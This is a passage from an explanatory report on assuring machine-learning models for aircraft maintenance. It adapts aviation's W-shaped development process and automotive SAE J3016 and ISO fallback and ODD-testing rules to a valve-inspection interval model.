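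Traceability transfers from airborne systems to maintenance almost unchanged. EASA and Daedalean's first project produced the W-shaped process, which adds steps for data and learning to the conventional V-shaped development process. Developers write requirements, collect data to match them, train and test the model, and then test it again on the computer that will run it. Finally, they check independently that the data met the requirements and that they used it correctly. A maintenance team can follow the same steps and justify each limit with a calculation that a reviewer can repeat, as with the 20-mile range above.

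The second round of tests may be easier for a model that runs on the ground. Cima and colleagues warn that a model can lose its performance guarantees when it moves from the development computer to the aircraft. In the collision-avoidance system, the networks are used mainly because the full table needs too much memory for certified aircraft hardware. An airline's server rarely has this problem, but the team should still repeat the tests after any change to the server or its software.

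The exit rules for cars can serve as a list of questions for a maintenance specification:

- How long may conditions stay outside a limit before the fallback starts?
- Who receives the request to take over, and how much time do they have?
- What happens if nobody responds?
- Is there a degraded mode between full use and none?

J3016 is particularly useful on the third question. Some vehicles stop automatically if a Level 3 user does not respond, and SAE International classes this as a function of the vehicle, not of the automated driving system. The stop can therefore still work if the driving system fails completely. Maintenance gets the same protection if the planning software restores the old due date itself.

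A degraded mode could shorten the interval from 1,500 flights to 1,000 where the model has less evidence. The team would still have to show that the model's miss rate is acceptable at 1,000 flights. If the team cannot show this, the valve should return to the 500-flight check.

ISO also recommends testing the system inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including checking that it does not start when conditions are wrong. For the valve, a tester could submit a record from modification 0 and confirm that the system returns no score and the planning software keeps the 500-flight interval. This test takes a few minutes and needs no faulty valves.

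Neither the seconds-long takeover nor the expectation that a person will notice certain problems without an alert applies to aircraft maintenance. SAE International expects a Level 3 user to respond to a burst tyre because the car pulls to one side. It does not expect the user to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror, since the loss is not apparent and does not affect the automated driving. A new valve seal or a change in recorder software is just as hard to notice, but it can make every later prediction unreliable. The monitor and the configuration records therefore have to detect such changes, because maintenance staff cannot be expected to notice them unaided.
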